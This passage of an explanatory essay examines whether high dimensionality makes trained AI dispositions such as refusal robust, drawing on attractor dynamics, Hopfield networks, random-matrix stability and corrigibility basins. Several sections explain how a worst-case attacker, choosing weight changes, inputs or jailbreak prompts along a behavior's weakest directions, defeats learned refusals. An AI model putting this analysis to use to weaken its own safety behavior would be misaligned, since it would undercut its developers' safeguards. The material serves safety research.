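# Does High Dimensionality Make Trained AI Behavior More or Less Robust?

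## What is a learned behavioral attractor, and which dimensions are being counted?

Training leaves an artificial neural network with tendencies that no programmer wrote down as rules. A chatbot refuses requests for weapon recipes, or keeps the same polite character through a long conversation, because of how training set its billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers want to know how well such tendencies withstand disturbances, and whether having so many adjustable numbers helps or hurts. One argument is that a tendency should be hard to dislodge if thousands of constraints hold it in place at once. Adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent) count against this argument. People on both sides appeal to "high dimension", often with different spaces in mind,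 and many of them borrow the word "attractor" from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

### Networks and their dispositions

A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure that passes numbers through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer contains many simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, describes training as running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Chatbots are trained in stages. Developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data or by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer. Refusals and a steady assistant character come mostly from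 fine-tuning. After training, the weights are frozen, so they don't change while the public uses the model.

The input is what the user supplies, such as an image's color values or a text prompt. The software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes one input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

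A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when the occasion arises. A thing can have one without ever showing it, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates everyday names such as "fragile" and "soluble" from fuller descriptions that include the trigger and the response, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck. The fuller descriptions are more useful for AI because a test needs both parts. For example, "declines when a user asks how to poison someone" is easier to test than "harmless". *AI character is a big deal*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions", with honesty and obedience among its examples. The essay also counts the software around the model as part of an AI's character, including any filter on its output. Training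 therefore produces only part of an AI's character in this sense, since a filter would still block bad answers even if the network lost its disposition to refuse.

Whether a given model has stable dispositions at all is an empirical question, and asking the model is a poor way to answer it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's self-reports on a questionnaire may not match how it acts. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a profile describes a model only if it reappears across different questions, framings and tasks. The profiles of the dozens of models in that study mostly failed to meet this standard.

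Some evidence suggests that models have tendencies that persist when the prompt changes. *EigenBench* (2025), a method that scores models on how well their behavior fits a set of values, tested five models with each of five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. This split would change if the personas were more or less alike. Still, the model's share is well above zero, and it is what one would expect if training leaves real but fairly modest tendencies that instructions can largely mask.

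### Attractors and basins

A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is nudged, it returns there. The bottom is an attractor, which is a state, or set of states, that a system returns to after a small enough disturbance. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at the attractor. For the ball, this is roughly the inside of the bowl. A push that carries the ball over the rim takes it out of the basin, and it settles somewhere else.

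A state is an attractor only if the system returns to it after a small push, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl will stay there if nothing touches it, but the slightest push sends it away for good. A ball on a level table, pushed an inch, rests an inch away and neither returns nor rolls further. Much of the confusion about neural networks comes from mistaking this last kind of state for an attractor.

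Many systems have several attractors. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalog of such systems, gives the example of a coin toss, where the first flick determines whether the coin settles on heads or tails. It also notes that an outside push can later switch a system from one state to another. Researchers therefore have to check a system twice after a disturbance, first to see whether it moved and later to see whether the change lasted. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) makes this distinction central for language models that run on their own output, because a run can visibly change course and then drift back.

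In work on neural networks, "attractor" has at least three uses.

One concerns the weights. Picture weight space, which has one dimension for each weight, so that a single point in it is a complete setting of the network. Above it lies the loss landscape, the surface that gives the network's error at each point. The usual training method, gradient descent, moves the weights downhill in small steps:

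new weights = old weights − step size × slope

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes how training draws the weights toward the low points and flat valleys of the loss surface, whose basins divide up all of weight space. These are attractors in the literal sense, but only while training runs. If someone adds noise to the weights of a finished model, the noise stays because nothing pulls the weights back.

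Papers about finished models still use the word "basin". *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a region of weight space in which a model's benchmark scores stay nearly identical. "Stability region" is a safer name, because weights moved within the region need not return to where they started. Fine-tuning does move the weights downhill again, but on a new loss surface defined by the new data, and the original weights may lie on a slope of that surface.

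Activations still move after training, from one layer to the next, every time the model reads a token. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that later layers move disturbed activations back toward the regions where activations from ordinary text lie. Each layer is one step, so any such pull has only a few dozen steps to act on a token.

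The remaining use of "attractor" concerns whole conversations, where the state is the text so far and each reply changes it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe stable patterns of behavior that long exchanges between models settle into regardless of topic. They call these patterns "attractor-like", by analogy with dynamical systems.

Evidence about one level (weights, activations or conversations) does not automatically apply to the other two. For example, a chatbot's conversations may always drift back to the same courteous manner even though brief fine-tuning of its weights would make it behave quite differently.

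### Four counts of dimension

A dimension is an independent way in which something can vary. Several different things vary in a neural network, so the number of dimensions depends on which one is being counted. For example, Meta's language model Llama 3 8B has roughly 8 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, represents each token by 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

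| Count | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A color image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel | 3,072 |
| Weights | Llama 3 8B | About 8 billion |
| Activations | Llama 3 8B, for one token | 4,096 after each layer, or about 131,000 over all 32 |
| Independent constraints on a behavior | Refusal of harmful requests | Unknown from the design; researchers have to measure it |

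Text fits the first row awkwardly because a word such as "poison", unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. A prompt is a sequence of separate choices, with 128,000 options at each position for this model, so "a small disturbance" needs a new definition before geometry can be applied to it.

The number of constraints on a behavior can't be looked up in a model's specifications. If a behavior stays the same as long as k independent constraints on the weights hold, then to a first approximation each constraint removes one direction in which the weights can move freely. With 8 billion weights and, for illustration, 10,000 constraints, the weights could still move in more than 7.99 billion independent directions without changing the behavior. The number of directions that matter to a given behavior is its effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the number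 of weights. It also doesn't equal the number of training examples, because a thousand examples of refusing much the same request may impose only a handful of independent constraints.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument over brain recordings. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, traces much of it to the lack of a single definition of the word, and uses a paper crane to explain. The sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but the crane folded from it takes up three dimensions. In rats, the activity of hundreds of "grid cells", neurons that help the animal keep track of its position, mostly stayed within about six dimensions. Within those six, it lay close to the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut shape. So there are at least three valid ways to count the activity's dimensions: hundreds if one counts neurons, about six for the space the activity fills, and two for the surface it lies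 near.

Likewise, whether high dimension makes trained behavior robust can depend on which of the four counts is meant, and the counts need not rise together. For example, a developer can double the number of weights in a model without changing its vocabulary or the list of things it ought to refuse.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

Most arguments about high dimension rely on the same geometric comparison between random and worst-case perturbations. A random perturbation is a disturbance whose direction is set by chance, while a worst-case perturbation is a disturbance of limited size whose direction is chosen to do the most damage.

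Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It answers "yes" when this score is above zero. Adding a disturbance δ of length r to the input shifts the score by w·δ = r‖w‖cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between δ and w. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared components.

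In the worst case, the disturbance points directly along or against w, so cos θ is 1 or −1 and the score shifts by r‖w‖.

If δ points in a random direction, dividing it by r gives n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/n. We can choose the first axis to lie along w, which makes the first coordinate cos θ. So cos²θ averages 1/n, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size, and the score shifts by about **r‖w‖/√n**.

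The ratio between the two shifts is √n, which is about 55 for the small color image (n = 3,072) and about 89,000 for a disturbance to 8 billion weights.

The gap is easy to see when all 3,072 weights equal 1. Raising every input by a small amount ε raises the score by 3,072ε. If a coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls by ε, the disturbance has the same length, but the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 55ε. Fewer than one random direction in a million shifts the score by even a tenth of the worst-case amount.

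All of this assumes a disturbance of fixed length r. With ‖w‖ also fixed, adding dimensions leaves the worst-case shift unchanged and makes the typical random shift smaller, so high dimension appears to help. If the typical disturbance to each number is instead fixed at σ, the total length is σ√n, which grows with n. The random shift then stays at about σ‖w‖, while the worst-case shift for a disturbance of that length grows as σ√n‖w‖, so high dimension appears to hurt. The ratio of the worst-case shift to the random shift is √n in both cases. People who seem to disagree about the effect of dimension sometimes differ only in what they hold fixed.

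An early calculation illustrates the first of these pictures. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a linear classifier whose answer can be changed by a worst-case disturbance of length 0.1 in any number of dimensions. At 2,500 dimensions, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long. This is consistent with the square root of 2,500, which is 50, because 15 is a guaranteed minimum and allows the noise to change the answer only 1% of the time, a stricter test than the typical case.

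Real networks are not linear, but close to any one input, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear one, with the local slope of its score in place of w. It matters how far from the input this approximation holds. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n relation still holds, up to constant factors, if the boundary between two answers is close enough to flat. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, √n is about 400. In one of their examples, a worst-case change too faint to notice led a network to label a cauliflower an artichoke, while random noise had to be plainly visible to do the same.

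Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli's team also studied an attacker who can choose the worst direction, but only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of n. The disturbance then has to be √(n/m) times as long as in the unrestricted worst case. If the attacker controls a random 1% of the dimensions, that factor is only 10. The team tested the formula on four pairings of network and image collection, and even at 1% the average result was within about 10% of the prediction. A network that withstands random disturbances may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with partial control.

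In weight space, the formula's linear term vanishes at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, because the slope there is zero. A disturbance of length r then raises the error by about ½r² times the curvature in its direction. For a random direction, this is on average the mean curvature, so the gap between the worst direction and a random one is the ratio of the largest curvature to the mean. If the valley curves equally in every direction, there is no gap. If it curves in only one direction out of n, the gap is n, which is far more than √n. The figure of 89,000 therefore applies to a score that still has a slope at the trained weights, and it does not predict how much a model's training error would rise.

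### What "robust" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a disposition is robust if it survives random perturbations, such as noise in the weights or harmless typos in a prompt. This is the sense in which the √n argument favors large networks.

A learned behavior can be robust to ordinary further training, as when a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer records with no wish to change how the model handles dangerous requests. The new data determine the direction of the resulting weight change, so it is neither random nor chosen to cause harm. Geometry alone does not determine how closely that direction aligns with the directions that matter for refusal, so the alignment has to be measured. Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing fine-tuning, random and worst-case weight changes of equal length.

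A behavior can also be robust to a deliberate attack, in which someone searches for the input, prompt or training data that will defeat it. This kind of robustness depends on the weakest direction the attacker can find and reach, no matter how many harmless directions surround it.

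## Why might many simultaneous constraints make behavior stable?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of examples of refusing to help a poisoner, each with different wording and a different excuse. The trained weights have to fit all the examples at once. If a disturbance spoils the response to one example, the constraints from the others still favor refusing. The more constraints support a behavior, the more of them a disturbance has to break to change it, and a network with billions of weights can satisfy a great many.

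The mathematics behind this argument is sound, and engineers rely on it to protect data from errors. Several writers on AI safety forums make a related but looser argument that good values sit in a "broad basin of attraction".

### Broad basins of good values

The best-known version comes from *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), which calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An AI would ordinarily prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences would persist. A corrigible AI would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knew these only roughly, it would know that the overseer wants the rough version to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points would therefore lead to the same good end. Christiano compares this to walking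 along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

This is an attractor in the strict sense, because errors shrink over time. They shrink through a process of correction that doesn't depend on the number of constraints and works only while a human or AI is modifying the system or building the next one.

In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley extends the claim from corrigibility to human values in general. A capable enough AI that started close to those values would work out that it should learn them better. Dearnaley says the AI must be willing to change its own preferences and must care what people want, and its repeated changes must make net progress without taking it out of the basin. Even a very capable AI starts outside the basin if it doesn't care what people want.

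Another suggestion from forum discussion relates more directly to the number of dimensions. People may get along because many separate values compete to influence what each person does. If a system pursues any single measure of what people want hard enough, the measure stops tracking what they want. With many measures, a plan that exploits a flaw in one would score badly on the rest. Nobody in that discussion tested the idea, and it works only if the measures have different flaws.

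Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin of stable behavior, and sees the task as designing agents that stay inside under likely changes. A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) similarly guesses that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Suppose a basin in 1,000 dimensions extends 100 units from its center in 999 of them and 1 unit in the last. A random push of length 10 from the center typically moves the system only about 0.3 units along the thin dimension, so it stays inside, but a push of length 1.1 aimed along that dimension takes it out. Calling this basin "broad" is therefore fair when discussing accidents but badly misleading when discussing attackers, who can choose the direction of the push.

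In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) doubts that the correction process would reach the flaws that matter. Gillen compares the problem to that of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests quickly expose leaks and drag. After fixing those, the builder learns very little from more lake tests and must reason about how the ocean differs. Gillen argues that AI developers are in a worse position because the easy fix for bad behavior is to train on examples of it, which removes the behavior in tests without showing whether its cause is gone.

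*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025) offers a little evidence on whether today's training methods all lead to the same values. In its test, 22 models from five companies rated how much they would want more or less of each of 173 traits. The author scored each trait for how "aligned" it was and correlated those scores with the models' ratings. The correlation was 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1. Every model opposed becoming more deceptive or more harmful, but the author concluded from the gap between companies that models become aligned because developers aim for it, not on their own.

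That conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. The test relies on self-reports, and it scores obedience as aligned and independence as misaligned. The author also didn't check whether a model returns to its original behavior after being pushed away from it. The result isn't evidence for or against Christiano's claim, which is only about systems that are already corrigible.

### Redundancy

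The many-constraints argument proper needs no theory of values. Suppose m constraints each push a decision toward the right answer with strength 1, and each carries its own random error of typical size σ. The pushes add up to m. The errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only σ√m, and

signal ÷ noise = m ÷ (σ√m) = √m ÷ σ

Suppose each constraint pushes behavior 1 unit in the same direction, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ = 5. A single constraint is nearly useless, because its error is five times its push. Ten thousand constraints together give a push of 10,000 with an error of about 500, because independent errors partly cancel.

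Engineers use the same principle in the repetition code, the simplest way to protect a message from errors. The sender transmits 101 copies of a single yes or no, and the receiver accepts the majority answer. If each copy has a 30% chance of arriving wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than once in 50,000 times. The code also works if an adversary chooses which copies to flip, as long as they flip no more than 50, because the remaining 51 are still a majority.

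Many constraints can make a behavior more stable if each one is a redundant support, but they make it more fragile if each one is a requirement that must be met. The copies in a repetition code are supports, since the message survives as long as most of them do. By contrast, a thousand independent requirements that each hold with probability 99.9% all hold together only 37% of the time. Refusal in a chatbot probably involves both kinds of constraint. Several cues in one prompt may each be enough to suggest danger, but refusing every request of this kind means meeting a separate requirement for each request.

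Supports help only if they are independent. If the errors of any two constraints have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) instead of mσ². The m constraints then do the work of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Constraints (m) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
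| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between constraints makes a thousand of them equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding more does almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. This is a serious problem for the argument, because traits in language models do tend to vary together. It also quantifies Gillen's complaint about the shipbuilder, whose thousand tests on a lake all miss whatever the lake fails to reveal.

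The other condition is that an attacker has to defeat each support separately. In the repetition code, an attacker must flip 51 of the 101 copies to defeat the majority, and doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the flips required. But if a program generates all 101 copies from one stored number, changing that number flips every copy. The copies may still have looked independent under random noise on the line, which hits each one separately. Similarly, a thousand learned refusals protect a chatbot against an attacker only to the extent that no single change disables many of them together.

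### Memories as attractors

The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is a good place to test the argument because its attractors are literal and its constraints are easy to count. It has N simple units, or neurons, each of which is either +1 or −1. A memory is a particular pattern of these values. The network stores p memories in the connections between neurons. Writing ξᵢ(μ) for the value of neuron i in memory μ, the connection between neurons i and j is

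wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × the sum over all memories μ of ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ)

Two neurons that agree in most memories therefore get a positive connection, and two that usually differ get a negative one. To recall a memory, the user sets the neurons to a damaged version of it and lets them update one at a time:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ (over all j other than i), then xᵢ becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative

Each state of the network has an energy,

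E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ (over all pairs with i ≠ j)

When neuron i flips to match the sign of hᵢ, the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. The energy never rises, and the network has only finitely many states, so the updates must end at a state where the rule changes no neuron. If the network doesn't store too many memories, they are among these end states, and each has a basin of damaged versions that the updates restore to the original.

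The redundancy argument applies here because every other neuron acts as a support for neuron i. When the network is in a stored state, that memory contributes N small terms to hᵢ, which all have the same sign and add up to about 1. The other memories contribute terms with effectively random signs, which add up to an error of about √(p/N). With 1,000 neurons and 10 memories, the error is about 0.1 and recall is nearly perfect.

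Storing more memories increases error, which limits a network's capacity. *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states* (Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2017) gives the standard figures for random memories: a network of N neurons can recall about N/(2 ln N) of them exactly, or 0.14N if a few wrong neurons are acceptable. For 1,000 neurons, that is 72 and 140 memories. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (Hillar and Tran, 2014) gives a limit of N/(4 ln N), half the figure for exact recall, if every memory has to be perfect. Better learning rules increase capacity, but no rule can store more than about 2N random patterns.

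A network's basins shrink long before it reaches its capacity. If a fraction c of the neurons start out wrong, the signal falls from 1 to 1 − 2c, while the error from the other memories stays the same. In a network of 1,000 neurons with 30% of them wrong, the signal is 0.4. With 10 memories, the signal is four times the typical error, and one round of updates leaves about one neuron in 30,000 wrong. With 100 memories, the typical error is 0.32, and about one neuron in ten is still wrong after the first round. Chaudhuri and Fiete think any system that stores information faces this trade-off between capacity and robustness to noise, because recovering from noise takes redundancy, and redundancy uses up states that could have stored other information.

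Adding neurons makes a fixed set of memories more robust. But if the number of memories grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the ratio p/N stays the same and the typical error does not shrink. This matters for language models because developers generally build larger ones to teach them more.

### Designs that escape part of the trade-off

It's easy to build a network with a huge number of stable states if their basins of attraction can be small. Hillar and Tran note that a network of N neurons with random connections has about 1.22ᴺ stable states, but their basins become vanishingly small as the network grows.

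Hillar and Tran's own design does much better by restricting what counts as a memory. Each neuron stands for a possible link between two points, and a memory is a group of points that are all linked to one another, with no other links present. A network with 128 points has 8,128 possible links, each with its own neuron, and stores every group of 64 points. This gives it about 10³⁷ memories, against roughly 1,100 for an ordinary Hopfield network of the same size. Hillar and Tran proved that as such networks grow, they recover from random flips of any fraction of neurons below half. The stored memories are redundant because each link in a group shares an endpoint with 124 others in the group, all of which support it.

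An attacker who chooses which neurons to flip needs far fewer flips. Two groups that share 63 of their 64 points differ in only 126 links, so 64 well-chosen flips, under 1% of the neurons, leave the state closer to the wrong memory than to the right one. Chaudhuri and Fiete make the same criticism more generally, saying that about √N chosen flips are enough to cause an error the network can't undo.

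Chaudhuri and Fiete's alternative shows how much the arrangement of constraints matters. They start with a simpler network that can fail to correct errors. It stores the valid messages of the Hamming code, a classic error-correcting code that protects seven yes-or-no values with three constraints, as energy minima. If one neuron is wrong, the network may flip a second one, because that also lowers the energy, and settle on the wrong message. The constraints detect the error but don't identify which neuron is wrong, so more than half of the possible next flips lower the energy or leave it unchanged, and only one of them restores the correct message.

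In the improved design, each neuron takes part in 5 to 10 small constraints, and each constraint covers 2 to 6 neurons, connected at random. A neuron tends to flip if more of its constraints are violated than satisfied. Because the connections are sparse and random, any small set of neurons touches many different constraints, so a few errors can't easily mask one another. The number of stable states grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the network corrects errors in a fixed fraction of them. That fraction is small (one simulated example started with 4% of 500 neurons wrong), but the proof limits only how many neurons are wrong, so the constraints keep the network stable even when an attacker chooses the errors. This works because the designers chose both the constraints and the permitted memories, which doesn't happen by default when a network is trained on arbitrary data.

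### Dense associative memory

Another way to store more is to let neurons interact in groups of three or more instead of pairs. The result is called a dense associative memory, with energy

E = −(1/Nⁿ⁻¹) × the sum over all memories μ of (Σᵢ ξᵢ(μ)xᵢ)ⁿ

where n is the size of the groups. Apart from constants, n = 2 gives back the Hopfield network. The inner sum measures how closely the current state matches a memory. Raising it to a higher power makes the best match count for much more than the many poor ones, and capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹ instead of N.

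Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, tested this at realistic sizes with n = 3. A network of 500 neurons reliably stored 16,915 random memories and recalled them even with 15% of the neurons wrong, whereas 0.14N would be 70 memories. But groups of three allow about 21 million connections among 500 neurons, compared with 125,000 for pairs, and the amount of information stored still grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections.

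Basins still shrink as the network fills up. Gaikwad measured how often recall succeeded at different loads, where load is the number of memories divided by N². These are averages over networks of 200, 400 and 600 neurons:

| Neurons wrong at the start | Load 0.005 | Load 0.01 | Load 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99% | 98% | 68% |
| 35% | 94% | 86% | 49% |
| 38% | 81% | 48% | 11% |
| 40% | 48% | 20% | 2% |

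The edge of the basin, where recall fails about half the time, moves in from 40% to 35% as the load quadruples.

Network size had a large effect that the averages don't show. At load 0.005 with 38% of neurons wrong, recall succeeded 53% of the time with 200 neurons, 88% with 400 and 100% with 600. The largest network also stored nine times as many memories as the smallest, 1,800 against 200. Higher dimension clearly made the attractors sturdier here. Random patterns overlap less in more dimensions, so there is less interference between each memory and the ones most similar to it.

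Gaikwad also tried an adversary that repeatedly flipped the neurons with the weakest support. With 500 neurons and 1,250 memories, the network withstood flips of about 16% of its neurons per round for ten rounds. An adversary that picked at random among vulnerable neurons had to flip just as many. These results are encouraging, but neither adversary steered the network toward a particular rival memory, and one that did might do better.

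The good results depend on the memories being random. Gaikwad made a third of them partial copies of one pattern, with a 25% chance of copying each neuron, and started recall with 20% of neurons wrong. In a network of 500 neurons, success fell from 98% with 500 memories to 2% with 2,000. With fully random memories, success was still 100% with 12,500 memories. The network also did worse with photographs. It recalled 10 small black-and-white images almost perfectly, but with 100 images it succeeded only 53% of the time, whether 10% or 30% of the pixels were wrong. Starting closer to the images didn't help because many of them were no longer stable states. What a chatbot learns surely resembles the photographs more than random patterns, since people reuse the same words and ideas across topics.

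### Counting constraints

In a Hopfield network, the neurons' states change while the connections stay fixed. Moving a language model's weights changes its connections, so constraints that limit this movement have to apply to the weights themselves. Each independent linear constraint removes only one direction in which the weights can move, so a million of them would leave more than 99.9% of the directions free in a model with 8 billion weights.

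A random change to the weights puts only about 1% of its length into the million directions that matter, which helps protect behavior from accidental changes. However, someone who knows those directions can make a change that lies entirely within them.

Moving along the free directions can also be harmful, because it keeps only the million constrained quantities fixed. Anything else may change, including how the model responds to a kind of request that its training never covered. A million constraints can therefore fix a behavior exactly on the training examples without constraining it on new ones.

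*Broad Basins and Data Compression*, a forum post, proposes a way to count the constraints that training data places on a network's weights. The method finds the dimension of the set of all weight settings that fit the training labels, then subtracts it from the total number of weights. The result is roughly the number of weights the network uses to store its data. A network that stores the same data in fewer weights has more free directions, and so more ways to change without losing what it learned. Each constraint is a condition the weights must meet, so by this measure, a behavior defined by fewer constraints leaves the weights more room to change.

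## What happens to stable states and their basins as a system gains dimensions?

A Hopfield network that stores a fixed set of memories becomes more robust as it gains neurons, because its learning rule makes each new neuron help stabilize those memories. When the parts of a system affect one another at random, adding parts makes the system less stable, and past a certain size it almost certainly becomes unstable. Mathematicians have proved results about the number of stable states in large systems and the shape of the basins around them. Most of these results concern systems that, unlike trained networks, are either random or highly regular.

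### May's bound

In the mid-twentieth century, most ecologists believed that an ecosystem with more species would recover better from a shock, much as the many-constraints argument would suggest. Robert May challenged this in 1972 with a simple model, which Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, write as

rate of change of yⱼ = −μyⱼ + Σₖ Jⱼₖyₖ

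Here yⱼ is how far the population of species j is from its equilibrium, the level at which it would stay if nothing disturbed the system. Without effects from other species, each deviation shrinks at rate μ. Jⱼₖ is the effect of species k on species j. May had no data on most of these effects, so he drew them at random, with mean zero and typical size σ.

Each of the N species then receives about N random pushes. They partly cancel, which leaves a total of about σ√N. Some combination of deviations grows at roughly this rate, and the system is stable only if the damping is faster:

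μ > σ√N

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limit is N = 100 species. A system of 80 species is very probably stable, while one of 150 is very probably unstable, even though each species would be stable alone.

The same square root appeared in the argument for redundancy, where adding constraints helped because their combined effect grew faster than their combined error. But in May's model, more species bring only more random interactions, while the stabilizing force stays at μ.

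The bound also assumes that σ stays fixed as N grows. If the typical coupling shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, then σ√N stays the same and size alone never makes the system unstable. Engineers usually scale a neural network's starting weights in roughly this way, using smaller weights when each unit has more inputs. Sparse connections also make stability easier to achieve, because if only a fraction C of the possible couplings exist, the limit applies to σ√(NC). In the example above, 1,000 species could be stable if each interacted with only 5% of the others.

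### From one equilibrium to exponentially many

May's equation describes only the neighborhood of one equilibrium, so it can't tell us where a system goes after leaving it. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko studied a version that covers the whole space of states, replacing the fixed couplings with smooth random functions:

rate of change of xᵢ = −μxᵢ + fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N)

The behavior depends on the ratio m = μ/(σ√N), which is 1 at May's limit. If m is above 1, the average number of equilibria approaches one as N grows. If m is below 1, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko proved that the average number grows as

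e^(NΣ), where Σ = ½(m² − 1) − ln m

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, a system of 400 variables has m = 0.5 and Σ ≈ 0.32, and so roughly 10⁵⁵ equilibria. Researchers had already found nearly the same growth in the number of equilibria in a model neural network with random connections, when that network was close to its own limit.

Few of these equilibria are stable, and in some systems none are. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2021), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, showed that the answer depends on how much of the random coupling is "gradient", meaning that it pushes the system downhill on some fixed surface. The remainder pushes the system around in circles, as when predators reduce their prey and then starve. Let τ be the gradient fraction, from 0 to 1. Below May's limit (m < 1), stable equilibria are common only if τ exceeds

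τ₀ = −½(1 − m)² ÷ (1 − m + ln m)

For the system with m = 0.5, τ₀ is about 0.65. If half of the coupling is gradient, the formulas give an average of about 10⁻¹⁰ stable equilibria per system, so at most about one system in ten billion would have any. If all of it is gradient, there are about 10¹² stable equilibria, but only about one equilibrium in 10⁴³ is stable, and most of the others are saddle points.

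These figures are rough because the formulas give only the leading exponential growth. They are also averages over many random systems, and a few unusual systems can dominate an average. For couplings that are not purely gradient, Ben Arous and colleagues relied on an estimate they conjectured but did not prove.

Idealized training by gradient descent is a purely gradient case, so this theory gives no reason to think large networks lack stable states where training can settle. If loss landscapes resembled random ones, the theory would predict a great many such states. Activations and conversations are not known to move downhill on any landscape, so they are less certain to have stable states.

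### Basins with tentacles

An attractor may have a large basin or a tiny one. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied basins in a ring of 83 identical oscillators. Each oscillator can be pictured as a clock hand that turns toward the hands on either side of it:

rate of change of θᵢ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

In one attractor, all the hands point the same way. In the others, called twisted states, each hand is turned slightly from the one before, so the hands make q full turns around the ring. With 83 oscillators, twisted states are stable for up to 20 turns in either direction, so there are 41 attractors in all.

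Two earlier teams had disagreed about the sizes of the ring's basins. One started the ring from random states, counted how often it settled into each attractor, and found that basin size falls as e^(−kq²). The other measured the distance from each attractor to the edge of its basin, assumed that the basin is a cube of about that width, and concluded that its size falls as e^(−4|q|).

Zhang and Strogatz pushed the ring away from several of its attractors, in 1,000 random directions each, and recorded how far it got before first leaving the basin. They also recorded how far random starting states were from the attractors they eventually reached. The two sets of distances barely overlapped, and nearly all of a basin's volume lay farther out than the first exit. Cubes based on the exit distances would fill less than 10⁻³⁴ of the whole space. When they kept pushing in one direction, the state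 often left a basin and later reentered it. They compared such a basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and almost all of its volume in long tentacles.

Their explanation is a counting argument that applies to many other systems. If every basin fitted inside a cube half as wide as the space, filling 83 dimensions would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, but the ring has only 41. Unless the number of attractors grows exponentially with dimension, some basins have to stretch across most of the space.

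In a high-dimensional space, almost every point is far from any given point, which helps explain why most of a basin's volume lies far from its attractor. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) found basins with a round core and long tails in packings of 32 soft spheres, which have 93 dimensions. In disordered packings, most of the volume was at distances where only about one in 10³⁰ directions led to a point inside the basin. However, Martiniani and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary cube looks "branched and threadlike" in some of the same measurements, because most of its volume is in its corners.

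The volume of a basin determines how likely a random starting state is to end there, which matters for training because training begins from random weights. Once a system has settled into a stable state, its robustness depends on how far the basin extends around that state in each direction. A basin with enormous volume can still offer little protection against a small push if its boundary is close to the stable state in some directions.

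### The shortest push and the typical push

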